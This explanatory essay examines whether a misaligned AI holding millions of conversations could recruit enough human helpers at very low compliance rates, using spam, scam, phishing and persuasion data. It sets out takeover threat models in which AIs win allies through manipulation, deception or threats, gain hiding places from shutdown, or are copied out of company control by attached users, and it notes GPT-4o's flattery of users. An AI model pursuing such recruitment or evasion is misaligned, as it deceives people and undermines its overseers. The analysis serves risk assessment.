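# The arithmetic of rare compliance across millions of AI conversations

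## What is the argument that a few compliant people per million are enough?

A company can run a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as thousands or millions of copies, each holding its own conversation. A human con artist or cult recruiter manages only a handful of conversations a day. Some writers on AI safety conclude that an AI system could gather a sizeable group of helpers even if nearly everyone refused, because it could ask so many people.

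The idea comes up mostly in discussions of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a system has no body, so it would need people, at least at first, to rent a building, open an account or do laboratory work. The same reasoning applies to a human fraudster or propagandist who uses a chatbot to persuade strangers.

Written out, the argument has four premises:

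1. An AI system can hold a very large number of conversations at once.
2. Some small share of the people in those conversations will do what it asks.
3. A small share of a very large number is still a large number of people.
4. That many people are enough for some important purpose.

The number of conversations is the best-supported part of the argument. ChatGPT alone handles more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the title of United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, though one user sends many messages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that hundreds of millions of people interact with AI-generated content daily. Almost any request will find someone willing to comply, so the argument depends on how small that share is and what the AI is asking for. Far more people will answer a question than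 will send money. The number of helpers that counts as "enough" gets the least scrutiny, and it could be anywhere from two people to two million.

### The chain of quantities

Between the first message and a useful deed there are several points where people drop out. Multiplying the share that survives each one gives the number who are left:

**useful compliers = N × r × p × f**

Suppose an AI system contacts strangers and asks each one to join a group chat, and the useful act is turning up at a certain building on a certain day. All the values in this table are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

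| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, number approached | How many people the outreach tries to contact | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| r, reach | Share of those approached who receive the message and enter a conversation | 10% | 1,000,000 |
| p, compliance rate | Share of conversations that end with the person doing what the AI asked (here, joining the chat) | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
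| f, follow-through | Share of those who comply at first who go on to complete a useful real-world act (here, turning up) | 20% | 20 |

Twenty people, or two for every million approached, turn up and form a small crowd outside the building, even though the AI failed in 999,900 of its million conversations.

But if N and p stay the same while reach (r) falls to 1% and follow-through (f) to 5%, the expected number of helpers is only 0.5. Someone who knows p exactly but knows nothing about r or f can't yet tell whether the argument works. The formula also counts only helpers. It leaves out the people who said no and might go to the police or a newspaper, and the resources used to run the 999,900 failed conversations.

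### Who has made the argument

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, that there could be an enormous number of AI copies. He uses estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra of the computing power needed to train and run an AI that can do roughly what a remote worker can. Training takes vastly more computing power than running a copy, so whoever built the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. If 300 million copies each talked to one new person a day, they could reach everyone alive in about four weeks, provided everyone answered.

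In Karnofsky's account, by contrast, the AIs themselves make up the large population. Human allies have the narrower job of renting servers and property, so that the AIs have somewhere to run that the authorities can't easily shut down. He expects AIs to win these allies through manipulation, deception and threats, but also through sincere promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. He doesn't say what share of people would accept. Like the small-share argument, his essay relies on numbers rather than ability. He grants for the sake of argument that the AIs are no cleverer than people, and tries to show that there is a problem anyway.

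Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come closer to arguing that a small share of people is enough in the official online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, they write that an AI could get outside help by paying, blackmailing or tricking people, or by "even just asking users for help". Their main example is GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model known for flattering its users. When OpenAI withdrew it, large numbers of users demanded it back, even though the model had not been trying to raise "an army of loyal supporters". They also mention a language model that caused hundreds of people to show up for a Halloween parade that did not exist.

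Abram Demski, in *abramdemski's Shortform*, describes the GPT-4o episode more harshly, saying that the model was shut down and its "brainwashed minions" got it back online. He worries most about attached users in leadership positions or with some kind of access, because they might try to copy the model out of the company's control.

The GPT-4o backlash is decent evidence that a vocal minority of users can change what an AI company does, but poor evidence about compliance, because by Yudkowsky and Soares's own account GPT-4o wasn't recruiting anybody. The users wanted their chatbot back for their own reasons, and complaining online takes little effort. The parade-goers went because they thought there was a parade. None of these people made a significant sacrifice because an AI had asked them to, which is what p is supposed to measure.

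The supplement also suggests that a superintelligent AI might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab" rather than a crowd. That lowers the bar for "enough", but it also shrinks the pool of people who could help. If 50,000 people in the world had the right access (another invented number), the reach and compliance rate from the table would yield an average of half a person, before anyone dropped out at the follow-through stage. To get two assistants, the AI would have to be much more persuasive with those particular people than with the average stranger. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would be. If so, it would get its assistants mainly through its persuasiveness, and the millions of conversations would matter very little.

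The clearest example of this multiplication comes from research on harm rather than on recruiting help. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, studied conversations for what they call disempowerment, roughly an AI distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. The rates were low, but Futurism's *Psychosis Epidemic* quotes the researchers as saying that, given the scale of AI use, "even these low rates translate to meaningful absolute numbers".

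Andy Masley does a similar calculation and draws the opposite conclusion. He assumes that 10,000 people have come to believe a chatbot is God and divides by the number of people who use chatbots weekly, about one in eight people on Earth, which gives one user in 100,000. He estimates that one user in 444 was already especially prone to religious delusions, so he would expect a few thousand strange cases even if chatbots were doing nothing unusual. This seems right as a point about blame, but it has less force against the recruitment argument, because a person who was always likely to obey a machine god is still a helper if they do what it asks. However, Masley's 10,000 people only hold a belief, and his figure doesn't show how many of them would act on a request.

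### Strangers and users

An AI can end up in all these conversations in two ways. It can contact strangers who did not ask to hear from anyone, as spammers do (outbound outreach), or people can start the conversations themselves, as ChatGPT's users do every day (inbound conversations).

With outbound outreach, N can be almost as large as the list of working addresses and phone numbers, and most of the loss comes early, when filters block the message or people ignore it. The best evidence comes from spam and fraud, where researchers have counted how many messages it takes to make one sale. With inbound conversations, the person is already there, so reach is close to 100% and N is the number of users who hear the request. The user may also have had hundreds of earlier conversations with the AI, which probably raises p. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes recent research suggesting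 that people tend to find an AI system's output more persuasive when their use of it is long and personal. But the AI can't choose who talks to it, and the company running it can read the logs and change or withdraw the model.

The inbound evidence consists mainly of chat records and reports of users in crisis. Current chatbots often push a user deeper into a delusion, but they don't seem to do so strategically. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, gives the example of a hedge fund manager who has fallen under ChatGPT's influence. The chatbot does not try to get him to pay vulnerable people to chat with it more. These cases are therefore a poor guide to an AI that set out to recruit people, which might get a higher rate of compliance or might get caught sooner.

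N, the number of people contacted, and p, the fraction who comply, have to describe the same kind of outreach. Billions of people have a phone, and a few chatbot users are devoted enough to do nearly anything for their chatbot, but the rate among chatbot users can't be applied to everyone with a phone. The devoted users became that way over months of conversations they chose to have, and a stranger who receives an unexpected message has no such history with the sender.

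### Most people, or just a few

The argument matters because it seems to avoid the much harder question of whether an AI could persuade most people of something they have good reason to doubt. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that an AI could, if the claim is only slightly outside accepted opinion. Its example is a busy politician whom an AI convinces that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining him. The example assumes that the AI has given excellent advice for a long time, that the politician's staff rely on it too, that it filters much of what he reads, and that nobody has put countermeasures in place. A sceptic can question any of these assumptions, for instance by asking why a rival AI wouldn't expose the lie.

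Even if no AI ever talks a sensible adult into anything foolish, the small-share argument can still work if one adult in ten thousand is not being sensible on a given day. The AI doesn't have to be exceptionally persuasive either. In laboratory studies, AI systems are often at least as persuasive as non-expert humans, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and ordinary human persuasiveness, repeated a million times, may be enough. A commenter on *My Brush with Superhuman Persuasion* says that super-persuasion is a matter of scale and cost, and guesses, without data, that under $100 of computing should be able to persuade "a substantial fraction of people".

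### What sceptics reply

Sceptics doubt that even a large number of compliant people would matter much. They argue that most people delete the message, and that many who agree to something in a chat will change their minds by the morning. Society reacts too. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the arguments about AI risk, sketches a possible world in which "much better ads are soon met by much better immune responses" (Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, where "x-risk" means existential risk). Persuading many credulous people also doesn't necessarily bring power. Grace argues that money, social standing, allies and evident trustworthiness help anyone gain influence, as intelligence does, and an AI may be short of all four. The people who are easiest to sway may be short of them too. The research institute RAND has studied AI-induced psychosis as a security problem.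 According to HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security*, RAND found that most reported cases involve people with earlier mental health conditions and that near-term effects on key national security roles are unlikely. RAND is more concerned about targeted manipulation, or future systems that influence high-risk individuals and groups.

Grace was answering the general case for AI catastrophe, and some of her points don't refute the small-share argument. For example, an immune response takes time, and a recruiter who needs twenty people once may finish before it arrives. Karnofsky expects some warning signs before an AI takeover but doubts they would be enough to stop it, because people in civil wars and revolutions quickly go from not fighting to fighting once they see a chance of winning. The two disagree most directly about allies, which Grace counts among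 the advantages an AI may not have and Karnofsky thinks an AI could recruit. Who is right depends largely on p and f for requests that involve some sacrifice by the helper, and neither essay estimates these values.

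## When is it right to multiply a small rate by a large number?

The expected number of compliers is N, the number of people approached, multiplied by p, the compliance rate. It is the average over many imagined repeats of the same campaign. For simplicity, we assume for now that everyone approached has exactly one conversation with the AI and that everyone who agrees follows through. With ten million conversations and a compliance rate of one in a million, the expected number is ten.

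Multiplying the rate by the number of people gives the correct average whether or not their answers depend on one another. Suppose ten million people always give the same answer, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that they all say yes. The expected number of yeses is still ten, because a one-in-a-million chance of ten million averages out to ten. But the AI would get no yeses in 999,999 campaigns out of a million, so a correct expected number can still be a poor guide to what will happen.

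### The chance of getting at least one person

Much more follows if the conversations are independent, meaning that one person's answer gives no information about anyone else's. Each person refuses with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all N refuse is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. For small p and large N this is very nearly e^(−Np), where e is a constant of about 2.718. The chance of at least one complier is therefore about

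**1 − e^(−Np)**

The number of compliers then approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events. This distribution depends only on the product Np, so ten million conversations at a rate of one in a million give about the same chance of any given number of compliers as 100,000 conversations at one in 10,000.

| Expected number (Np) | Chance of none | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least two |
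|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 39% | 9% |
| 1 | 37% | 63% | 26% |
| 3 | 5% | 95% | 80% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 99.995% | 99.95% |

In the less favourable version of the invented building example, the AI gets half a helper on average. If its plan needs only one person, it still succeeds 39% of the time. If the plan needs two people, like the one with the biolab assistants, the chance is 9%.

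The Poisson approximation still works when people have different probabilities of complying, as long as each probability is small. The sum of the individual probabilities then replaces Np. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the exact formula for the reverse of the recruitment problem, in which many people send queries to a model and its developer worries that at least one query will draw out something dangerous. They multiply together every query's probability of not doing so and subtract the result from one. Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while the public sends billions a day. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) likewise expect the public to encounter behaviour that is almost impossible to observe in testing.

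An example with human compliance comes from the 2012 US presidential election, when Facebook showed most of its adult American users a reminder to vote and news of friends who had already voted. It withheld both from a random 1%. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) matched about 15 million users to public voting records and estimated that the messages raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points. They multiplied this by the 14.5 million matched users assigned to get the messages, then scaled up because their records covered only about 40% of registered voters, which gave roughly 90,000 extra voters.

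Multiplying was legitimate here because the researchers measured the rate on the same population, with the same message, on the same day, and counted the act they cared about. Even so, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 0.44 percentage points, or about 11,000 to 160,000 extra voters. Most of that uncertainty comes from the comparison group, which had only 150,000 people.

### Ten expected, and probably none

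The table assumes that p is known. Suppose instead that p has a 10% chance of being one in 100,000 and a 90% chance of being zero. Ten million conversations would then produce either about a hundred compliers or none. The expected number is still ten, but the chance of no compliers rises from 0.005% to about 90%.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, found the same problem in arguments about extraterrestrial life. Our galaxy has so many stars that even a tiny chance of a civilisation around each one seems to guarantee that others exist, yet astronomers see no sign of any. In their toy example, the chance per star is the product of nine unknown factors, each between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to its average of 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 civilisations, and the chance of an empty one is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.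 When they instead drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time. The recruitment argument also multiplies uncertain factors, so using a best guess for each of r, p and f can leave out a large chance that one of them is close to zero.

A single AI model that uses one approach on everybody is closer to the all-or-nothing case than to the table. All the copies have the same training, so if something about the pitch makes people suspicious, that flaw will be in all ten million conversations, whereas ten million human recruiters would make different mistakes.

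How much the approach matters seems to depend on the request. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed an experiment in which a healthcare organisation sent fake phishing emails (messages that trick people into clicking a harmful link) to over 19,500 of its employees. Some emails fooled 1–2% of recipients and others more than 30%. By contrast, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models try eight strategies for getting people to sign a petition, and each strategy raised the share who signed by between 16 and 24 percentage points.

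An AI could also drop a pitch that fails and try another, which makes its results less all-or-nothing. That won't help if every pitch fails for the same reason, for instance because hardly anyone will break the law for a chatbot.

Correlated outcomes make both complete failure and a large success more likely, so they don't clearly support the sceptic. Which effect matters more depends on how many people the AI needs. If it needs twenty and p is definitely one in a million, the chance of getting at least twenty from ten million conversations is about 0.3%. In the all-or-nothing case, the chance is about 10%.

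### What a small study can rule out

Tiny rates are very hard to measure by asking n people and counting who agrees, because the true rate p could be above zero even if all n refuse. The chance of n refusals in a row is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if all n refuse, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero.

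Lowering the upper limit to one in a million would take three million refusals in a row. Hackenburg and colleagues ran unusually large experiments, with 14,779 participants altogether. If researchers asked that many people for a serious favour and everybody refused, the upper limit would be about one in 4,900, which allows for anywhere from zero to about 2,000 compliers in ten million conversations. If p were one in a million, a study of that size would find no compliers 98.5% of the time, so finding none would be very weak evidence either way. Finding one complier among 1,000 people wouldn't settle much either, because that result is compatible with any rate from roughly one in 40,000 to one in 180.

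*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper on this situation, warns that using the upper limit as a cautious estimate can backfire when the number goes into further calculations, and recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative". Here, the upper limit would give an estimate of 2,000 helpers from a study in which nobody helped, and a smaller study with the same result would give a higher estimate. A similar problem arises in drug regulation, where guidance applies the rule to side effects that never appeared in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make some side effects look more common than they are.

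Better methods exist for rare behaviour by language models. Jones, Tong and colleagues estimate how likely each query is to produce the bad output, even if it hasn't yet done so, and extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test. Their forecasts work for up to a thousand times more queries than they tested. Dorman and colleagues steer a model towards its rare outputs and then correct for the steering.

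Either seems hard to do with people, since nobody can ask the same person the same question ten thousand times and wipe their memory in between.

Counting mistakes also matter more when the thing being counted is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If one person in a million complies, and researchers mistake a joke or a misunderstanding for compliance once in 10,000 conversations, they will count about a hundred false compliers for every real one.

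### Why p changes as N grows

Even a well-measured rate p may be too high when applied to a hundred times as many people. A sensible recruiter contacts the most likely prospects first, so later ones are less likely to comply. People who have received the message warn their friends, and companies learn to block it.

Job applications show how fast recipients can adapt. In April 2023 the freelancing platform Freelancer.com gave many of its users a tool that writes tailored cover letters. Before that, workers who sent tailored letters were more likely to hear back. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after the launch. The drop appeared within the first month and was larger among experienced employers. It also affected letters that workers had written without the tool. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making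 Talk Cheap*, used data from the same platform and found that employers were willing to pay more for workers with customised applications before language models arrived, but not afterwards.

An AI that sends millions of thoughtful personal messages may make them worth less in the same way. The comparison makes the defence look somewhat stronger than it is, because the average job on the platform attracted about 51 bids and employers could look at each worker's record instead. Someone who gets a single friendly message has nothing to compare it with.

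Sometimes a rate seems to fall with scale only because early estimates were too high. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) studied nudges, small changes in wording or presentation meant to get people to do something such as sign up for a programme. In academic journals, the average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials by two large US nudge units, covering 23 million people, the average was 1.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to journals' preference for striking results, made worse by small samples. A value of p taken from a handful of published persuasion experiments is probably somewhat too high for the same reason.

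A larger number of people can also make up for a smaller rate. Facebook's reminder brought out about 60,000 extra voters in 2010 and 90,000 in 2012. The estimated effect per person was smaller in 2012, but Facebook had more users by then. Word of mouth can also spread a request, not only a warning. Jones, Bond and colleagues estimate that for each person the 2012 message directly persuaded to vote, about two close friends voted who otherwise wouldn't have.

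But N can't grow forever. If one in a million people complied, that would be 8,000 of the world's eight billion, and Karnofsky's 300 million AI copies would have spoken to everyone within a month. After that they would be asking people who had already refused.

### Messages, conversations and people

Some published rates are per message, some per conversation and some per person, and mixing them up can produce absurd totals. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain and colleagues, 2021) describes a company that sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Employees clicked on 5.67% of the emails, but 32.1% of employees clicked on at least one. Multiplying the rate per person by the number of emails would give about 38,000 clickers, more than twice the number of employees in the study.

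The share of people who click at least once grows with repeated attempts, but more slowly than it would if each email were an independent chance. With eight independent chances of 5.67%, about 37% of the staff would have clicked. The actual share was lower because some people clicked repeatedly; 1,448 of the 4,729 clickers did so at least twice. In the experiment that Ho and colleagues analysed, about 10% of recipients fell for a typical email, yet over 56% of employees clicked at some point in eight months.

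With chatbots, the gap between these rates could be much wider, because one user may have hundreds of conversations a year. If each conversation carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of compliance, a person who had 300 conversations would have about a one-in-3,300 chance of complying at some point. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Multiplying the number of messages by the rate for users would overstate the number of such messages sevenfold.

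### Small requests and large ones

The most tempting mistake is to measure p for an easy action and then use it for a harder one. In the first of their two experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had AI models talk to people about a real petition for about seven minutes. Compared with people who had chatted to an AI about a neutral topic, participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign the petition with their name and email address. But on average they gave only £0.08 more of their bonus money to the organisation behind it, and made only 2.3 more clicks when they could raise money for it by clicking on a screen up to 100 times.

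There is no standard discount for converting one rate into the other. In the phishing study by Lain and colleagues, 73% of clicks led to a more dangerous act, such as typing in a password, so a click was a fairly good predictor of that act. But typing in a password takes a few seconds and seems routine to the person doing it, whereas someone who knowingly takes a risk for an AI has time to reconsider.

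The petition effect also came mostly from people who already supported the cause. An AI asking for help with something almost nobody wants would have few such supporters. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the acts they measured as relatively undemanding, and leave open whether the effects would extend to getting vaccinated or going on a diet. Even those are much smaller requests than renting a building for an AI hiding from the authorities.

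## How often do strangers comply with mass messages?

Spam and fraud offer the best evidence on outreach to strangers, but spammers and scammers seldom publish their results. To calculate a conversion rate (the share of messages, views or visits that end in a sale or payment), outsiders have to find out how many people complied and how many messages went out. The number of messages is usually harder to find.

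### Spam from the Storm botnet

The most complete measurement comes from *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008), a study of spam sent by Storm. Storm was a botnet, a network of computers that criminals had infected and were using to send spam. Its operators passed instructions to these computers through intermediate machines. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues set up eight infected machines as intermediaries and altered the instructions that passed through them. Storm kept sending the same spam, but the links now led to harmless copies of the advertised websites.

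One copy was of an online pharmacy that mainly sold drugs such as Viagra. Visitors could fill a shopping cart, but they got an error page when they tried to check out, and the researchers counted each attempt as a purchase. Two other campaigns, "Postcard" and "April Fool", tried to spread Storm itself by telling people to install a program to see an electronic postcard. The researchers replaced that program with one that only reported that someone had run it.

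| Step | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails addressed | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 | 40,135,487 |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Reached an inbox | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Purchase attempts, or programs run | 28 | 316 | 225 |
| Emails per success | 12.4 million | 265,000 | 178,000 |

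Only 28 people tried to buy anything in 26 days, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 9 million emails to one in 19 million. Some addresses got the email more than once, so the rate per address was a little higher, at about one in 7.6 million.

Most of the emails were lost before anyone read them. Mail servers rejected about three-quarters of the pharmacy emails, and spam filters moved an unknown share of the rest to junk folders. To gauge how strict the filters were, Kanich and colleagues added test accounts to Storm's mailing lists. Gmail let about one pharmacy email in 15,000 into the inbox, Hotmail let in none, and the commercial filter at the researchers' department let in about one in 760.

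The one-in-12.4-million figure is hard to use because it combines reach (r) with the compliance rate (p). If every email that a server accepted had reached an inbox, one in 3 million would have led to a purchase. If all filters had worked like the department's, only about 455,000 emails would have reached inboxes, and the rate would have been one in 16,000. So even the best measurement of spam leaves p uncertain by a factor of a hundred or more.

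The malware campaigns did far better than the pharmacy campaign, mainly because a larger share of visitors complied after clicking. The pharmacy got one visit per 33,000 emails, and the two postcard campaigns got one per 22,000 and one per 15,000. But about one visitor in 12 ran the malware program, whereas only one in 376 tried to buy drugs. Running a free program probably felt like a much smaller step than paying an unknown pharmacy, although it was arguably more dangerous.

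Even the pharmacy's rate could produce a fair number of customers. The researchers estimated that they saw only about 1.5% of Storm's activity. If the rest of Storm's activity was equally successful, it all led to nearly 1,900 purchase attempts in under a month. The same group later studied the sales programmes behind several spam campaigns and found revenues of $400,000 to $1 million a month per programme, at about $50 per purchase, according to *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti, 2019). That implies roughly 8,000 to 20,000 purchases a month for each programme.

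All of this evidence is 18 years old, and Kanich and colleagues warned against using their rates in other contexts. Rates may vary widely between campaigns. The best-known earlier figure comes from a 2003 *Wall Street Journal* investigation of a spammer who had advertised a herbal stimulant in ten million emails and made about one sale per 2,800, more than 4,000 times the pharmacy's rate. That figure is anecdotal, but differences in products, mailing lists and spam filters could explain much of the gap.

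### Cryptocurrency giveaways on Twitter and YouTube

Unlike the Storm team, later researchers have been able to count payments without infiltrating anything. Many scammers now ask for cryptocurrency, and public ledgers called blockchains show every payment to a given Bitcoin address.

*Give and Take* (Liu, Kappos and colleagues, 2024) measures how often people pay giveaway scams. A scam website uses the name of a celebrity or company and promises to send back double whatever cryptocurrency people send in, then sends nothing. The researchers started with a list of 3,863 scam websites active in the first half of 2022 and found 361 of them in a total of 457,248 tweets. Within a week of a tweet, 528 senders made 671 payments. This is one victim for every 870 tweets (0.12%), which the researchers round to one in 1,000.

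For 26 weeks from July 2023, they ran software that searched YouTube for cryptocurrency livestreams and checked the links and QR codes on screen. It found 2,069 livestreams promoting a scam. This time they counted payments made during the broadcast or up to eight hours afterwards, and found 638 payments from 399 senders, which is about four victims per 100,000 views.

Across the two platforms, scammers took $4.62 million from about 930 victims. That is roughly $5,000 each on average, though a few very large payments made up much of the total.

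The time windows are partly guesswork. Counting every payment to the scammers' addresses, whenever it arrived, would raise the number from 671 to 1,633 for Twitter and from 638 to 2,074 for YouTube. But some of the people who paid may have found the website without seeing a tweet. The true rates could be two or three times as high as the published ones, or somewhat lower.

### Why a tweet, a view and an email are not comparable

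These rates aren't directly comparable, because an email goes to one address, while a tweet can have no readers or thousands, and Liu and colleagues had no view counts for tweets. The rate per scam tweet is 30 times the rate per livestream view and over 10,000 times the rate per spam email. But if the average scam tweet had a hundred readers (an invented number), only about one reader in 87,000 would have paid, a lower rate than for livestream viewers.

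A livestream view is more like an opened email than a sent one, because the viewer has already opened the broadcast. Dividing by broadcasts instead of views gives a much higher rate for YouTube, where 399 victims from 2,069 livestreams is about one victim for every five broadcasts.

Liu and colleagues accept that their rates and the 2008 email rate aren't directly comparable, but they doubt that this explains a gap of several orders of magnitude. They suggest that people know less about cryptocurrency fraud than about email spam, and that real stories of sudden cryptocurrency wealth make a giveaway more believable. Both explanations are plausible, but the gap is less certain than they suggest. The livestream rate of one in 26,000 views falls within the range for pharmacy emails that reached an inbox, one in 16,000 to one in 3 million, so livestream scams might not have done better than spam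 that got past filters.

### Extortion emails, phone calls and text messages

Some spammers email people, falsely claiming to have a compromising video of them, and demand cryptocurrency to keep it private. Mansharov and Bukhteyev (2019), in *In the Footsteps of a Sextortion Campaign*, followed payments to a botnet called Phorpiex for five months and estimated that about 150 people had paid. One of its emails demanded $800 and quoted a password of the recipient's from an old data leak. The botnet's mailing lists held up to 27 million addresses per campaign, so at most about one address in 180,000 led to a payment. The rate per email was probably much lower, because the botnet could email the same person repeatedly.

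Other studies of extortion emails count payments but can't produce a rate. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues had 4.34 million such emails and found about 2,300 payments, worth some $1.3 million over 11 months. A spam filter had blocked all 4.34 million, so the people who paid must have received other copies. Nobody knows how many other copies there were, so the ratio of one payment to about 1,850 emails is meaningless as a compliance rate.

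The newest data also don't show what share of people paid. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.9 million phishing emails that people and companies had reported between June 2025 and June 2026. Of the 2,539 different payment addresses in the emails demanding cryptocurrency, 215 (8.5%) had received money, about $415,000 in total. *Anansi* (2026), a study of job scams sent by message, also traces payments to scammers' wallets.

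Park and colleagues found that Bitcoin addresses that had received money appeared in 24 different emails on average, compared with fewer than two for addresses that had received nothing. Wider distribution seems to make it more likely that somebody pays, but it didn't reliably bring in more money. The address that appeared in the most emails (465) had collected only $1,801.

Phone calls get much higher rates. For *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues made automated calls in March 2017 to 3,000 Arizona State University staff who didn't know about the study. A recorded voice told them about a tax lawsuit, an unpaid bonus or something similar and asked them to type in the last four digits of their Social Security number. About 4.9% typed something. Excluding those who later said they hadn't believed the call, the researchers estimated that it had tricked 3.7%,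 even though most of the calls had gone to voicemail.

The study didn't record which digits people pressed, and a few people said they had made theirs up, so 3.7% may be somewhat too high. Asking for four digits is also a smaller request than asking for a full number.

Live callers may get even more people to comply. AARP, the American organisation for older people, reports that when a security firm used live callers to test over 20,000 employees, more than half of those who answered gave away compromising information. Warning people doesn't necessarily help much. Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson told 186 university participants to expect a scam call within three months, and a large fraction still fell for it.

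For text messages, the best figure is the number of cards stolen per click. Over seven months in 2023 and 2024, about 600 criminal groups and individuals used a phishing kit called Darcula to text people links to fake websites. According to TechRadar's *This dastardly phishing attack has stolen nearly a million credit cards*, targets clicked 13 million times and the scammers got 884,000 cards, or about one for every 15 clicks. The number of texts sent is unknown.

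### What accounts for the spread

The table lists these rates from lowest to highest. Only rows with the same kind of denominator are comparable.

| What people did | How researchers counted | Date | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to buy from a pharmacy | Replica website, links swapped in real spam | 2008 | 1 in 12.4 million emails sent | Kanich and colleagues |
| Ran a "postcard" program | Harmless copy of the malware | 2008 | 1 in 265,000 and 1 in 178,000 emails sent | Kanich and colleagues |
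| Paid an extortionist | Bitcoin payments to a botnet | 2019 | At most 1 in 180,000 addresses | Mansharov and Bukhteyev |
| Sent money to a "giveaway" | Payments during or soon after a livestream | 2023–24 | 1 in 26,000 views | Liu and colleagues |
| Sent money to a "giveaway" | Payments within a week of a tweet | 2022 | 1 per 870 tweets | Liu and colleagues |
| Typed in part of a Social Security number | Test calls to university staff | 2017 | 1 in 27 people called | Tu and colleagues |
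| Gave card details | Investigation of a phishing kit | 2023–24 | 1 per 15 clicks | TechRadar |
| Gave a live caller compromising information | Security firm's test calls | Undated | More than 1 in 2 people who answered | AARP |

Filtering explains part of the spread. Mail servers and spam filters stopped nearly all of Storm's emails, whereas Tu and colleagues' calls reached people's desk phones. The healthcare organisation's fake phishing emails, which presumably met no spam filter, fooled about 10% of recipients. To avoid filtering, some scammers now send their texts through iMessage and Google's equivalent. Krebs on Security (2025) puts the delivery rate there near 100% until Apple or Google suspends the account.

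Compliance also depends on who receives the message. Storm's operators wrote to any address they had, and very few of the recipients were looking to buy Viagra. The giveaway scammers advertised to people already interested in cryptocurrency. They put hashtags, often the name of a coin, in 96% of their tweets, and used a cryptocurrency keyword in the title, description or channel name of 93% of their livestreams. People who click on a link are an even more self-selected group, which is partly why rates per click are so high.

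The best evidence on trust comes from the phone experiment, because Tu and colleagues randomly assigned people to different versions of the call. Two versions in which the caller claimed to be from the US tax authority together tricked 3 out of 600 people. Two in which the caller claimed to be from an office at the university tricked 39 out of 600. The channel and the request were the same, so the thirteenfold difference came from the caller's claimed identity and the story that went with it. The giveaway scammers also exploited trust in people such as Elon Musk by using their names and faces.

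Compliance seems to depend on how large a request looks to the person at the time, and a liar can do a lot to change that. The contrast between Storm's pharmacy and its postcards fits the expectation that larger requests get lower rates. The giveaway scams fit it less well, since their victims sent thousands of dollars on average, but those victims expected to get twice as much back. The extortion victims thought they were protecting themselves, and the people on the phone thought they were sorting out their pay or taxes. Nobody in the table did a large favour for a stranger without expecting something in return, so these rates are probably too high for an AI that openly asks for that kind of help.

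### Ten million strangers

If someone approaches ten million strangers once each, the expected number who comply is 0.8 at the pharmacy's rate and 370,000 at the average rate for the automated phone calls. At the pharmacy's rate, there is a 45% chance that nobody complies. Both rates are per person or message approached, so they already account for losses from filters and unanswered calls, and multiplying by r again would count those losses twice.

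Storm's malware emails and the Phorpiex extortion emails fall in between, with roughly 40 to 60 people complying per ten million emails, though the extortion figure is an upper limit. Ten million livestream views would produce about 390 victims, but getting ten million people to open a broadcast is much harder than sending ten million emails.

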